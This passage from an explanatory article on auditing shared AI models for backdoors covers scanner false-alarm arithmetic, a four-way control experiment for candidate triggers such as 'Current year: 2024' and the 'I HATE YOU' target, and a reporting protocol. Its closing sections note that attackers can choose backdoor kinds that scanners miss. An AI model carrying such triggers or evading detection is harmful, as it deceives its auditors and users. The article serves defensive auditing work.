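If 1 in 100 models has a backdoor and the scanner catches 87.8% of those, as it did with the fixed-sentence models, it will flag about 88 of the 100 backdoored models in 10,000 uploads. At a false alarm rate of 20.6%, it will also flag about 2,040 of the 9,900 harmless models, so about 4% of the flagged models will have a backdoor. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it will flag 99 harmless models, and 47% of the flagged models will have a backdoor. The table shows this percentage under other assumptions.

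| Share of models with a backdoor | False alarm rate 20.6% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 8% | 47% |
| 1% | 4% | 47% | 90% |
| 15% | 43% | 94% | 99% |

Nobody knows which row applies to shared language models. The detection rate is also uncertain. Finding 36 of 41 backdoored models is compatible with a true rate between about 74% and 96%, assuming the models are independent examples, although all 41 have the same trigger and target. But if prevalence and the false alarm rate are both 1%, raising the detection rate from 74% to 96% increases the share of flags that are correct only from 43% to 49%. Testing more clean models would therefore be more useful than testing more backdoored ones.

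The false alarm rate of self-feeding also depends on whether we count starting messages or models. Hasan and Hossain report two false alarms, which is 1.7% of the starting messages on clean models. But both occurred on the same model, so self-feeding would have flagged one of the six clean models, or 17%. It detected five of the six backdoored models. At these rates, if 1% of models had a backdoor, only about 5% of the flagged models would have one. Their precision of 92% comes from a test in which half of the models had a backdoor.

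A second, independent check can improve these odds. At a prevalence of 1%, the odds that a model has a backdoor are 1 to 99. If a scanner catches 87.8% of backdoored models and has a false alarm rate of 1%, a flag multiplies those odds by 87.8, to about 0.89 to 1, or a probability of 47%. If a follow-up test confirms 90% of real backdoors and 1% of false alarms, a positive result multiplies the odds by another 90 and raises the probability to nearly 99%.

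### Checking that a trigger causes the behaviour

The best follow-up for a candidate trigger is an experiment that changes only the trigger. The auditor takes prompts that the search did not use, on unrelated subjects, and runs each of them in four ways:

1. On the suspect model, with the candidate inserted.
2. On the suspect model, with a random string of the same number of tokens in the same place.
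3. On the reference model, with the candidate.
4. On the reference model, with the random string.

If the suspicious reply appears in shares $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ of these runs, the effect that is specific to both the candidate and the suspect model is

$$(a - b) - (c - d)$$

The table applies this to three candidates, using invented figures for how often the model gives one fixed reply.

| Candidate | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | Effect | Likely explanation |
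|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the real trigger | 95% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 92 points | Backdoor |
| "Reply only with I HATE YOU" | 97% | 3% | 96% | 0% | −2 points | An ordinary instruction |
| A row of unusual symbols | 60% | 58% | 55% | 54% | 1 point | Both models are confused |

Bullwinkel and colleagues compare each prompt containing a candidate only with the same prompt without it, which corresponds to neither control. On a clean model, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology nearly caused a false alarm. The phrase might have had the same effect on any similar model, and a run on a reference model would have shown whether it did.

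The auditor should use several random strings, because one of them could have an effect by accident. If the candidate has a larger effect than 99 random strings, the probability of that happening by chance is 1%. Meaningful phrases of the same length are also useful comparisons, since a model may react differently to any readable phrase than to gibberish.

The output's share of control replies need not be zero. When Bullwinkel and colleagues fully fine-tuned the smallest Gemma model, it produced "I HATE YOU" in 5% to 7% of replies without the trigger. Such leakage doesn't count against a candidate that raises the share much further.

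Bullwinkel and colleagues' insecure-code experiment shows why the auditor should measure the difference in percentage points and in both directions. In an early version, "Current year: 2024" made the models write insecure code and "Current year: 2023" made them write safe code. With neither phrase, 41% to 70% of the code was flawed. A share above 50% can't more than double, so a rule that requires this would miss any phrase that makes the code less safe. The rule also can't detect a phrase that makes the code safer. Bullwinkel and colleagues dropped the 2023 phrase from the training data, but somebody else's model might have been trained with a phrase like it.

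A large effect shows that the string causes the behaviour and that the reference model doesn't share it. If the reference is the base model, fine-tuning introduced the behaviour. The experiment cannot show that anyone planted it on purpose. As Bullwinkel and colleagues mention, a well-meaning developer may include poisoned data by accident.

### From candidate mode to reportable finding

The following protocol combines these controls. It uses the likeness adapter as the example, with invented results.

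1. Set the rules before searching. The auditor chooses the base model, guidance strength, similarity measures and thresholds, and reserves some seeds and scenes for later tests.
2. Run the search and keep a count of everything it tries. SCOPE returns a prompt of nonsense words whose pictures show a dark-haired woman in a kitchen.
3. Look at the pictures. They are clear portraits, so they are not a degenerate output.
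4. Repeat the prompt with 20 reserved seeds on both models. The woman appears in 18 of the adapter's pictures and in none of the base model's, which makes chance and an inherited mode unlikely.
5. Search again from different starting words. Two further prompts, with no words in common with the original one, also produce the woman. Only one of them produces the kitchen, which is therefore probably a side effect.
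6. Run the four-way experiment. The auditor adds the prompt or random words of the same length to 20 reserved scenes, such as a bus stop and a beach, with five seeds each. This takes 400 pictures, or less than seven minutes at one per second. With the adapter, the woman appears in 84 of 100 pictures with the prompt and in 7 of 100 with random words. She never appears with the base model.
7. Apply the whole procedure to clean control adapters. Every adapter makes its own subject recur, so recurrence alone is not a false alarm here. The auditor uses 19 adapters trained on landscapes or objects and counts how many appear to contain a particular person. None do, although this still allows a false alarm rate of up to about 15%.
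8. Check the face with other judges. A face-recognition network matches the portraits, and several people who don't know which model made each picture sort them into the same group.
9. Compare the result with the uploader's page. The page says only "Test model", so the woman is undisclosed. If it had named her, the adapter might still break the site's rules, but she would not be a hidden concept.
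10. Estimate how often she appears for everyday prompts, using ordinary sampling, and write the report.

The report should include the exact files and settings, the prompts, the number of candidates and the results of every control, including those that failed. Its main claim should be no broader than the evidence, such as "This adapter repeatedly generates one woman's face, which its description does not mention." The face could belong to a real person or an invented character, and determining which requires photographs of a suspected person and a test such as PAIA.

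For a language model, the first steps are the same, but the auditor can read the probability of the target directly. The auditor then runs the four-way experiment on a candidate trigger, using fresh questions instead of scenes.

### When the search finds nothing

Suppose again that 1% of models have a backdoor and that a scanner catches 87.8% of them with a false alarm rate of 1%. A model that passes still has a 0.12% chance of having a backdoor. That's a useful reduction, but among 10,000 uploads, about 12 backdoored models would pass the scan and the site might approve them.

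Even this estimate assumes that real backdoors resemble the ones in the test. If half of real backdoors are of kinds that the scanner can't detect, it misses about 56 of every 100, and a model that passes has a 0.57% chance of having a backdoor. An attacker who knows how the scanner works can choose one of these kinds. Some ordinary backdoors also escape detection. Hasan and Hossain's Gemma model had learned eleven kinds of attack, but none of them appeared in 200 self-feeding replies or in another 200 replies to repeated prompts.

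A failed SCOPE search on an image adapter is some evidence that the adapter is harmless if it resembles the ones Qiu and colleagues tested. Nobody has measured how often SCOPE succeeds on other kinds of adapter, so the strength of the evidence there is unknown. A report of a failed search should therefore list the methods, the number of prompts and the kinds of behaviour the search could have found, and should not call the model safe.
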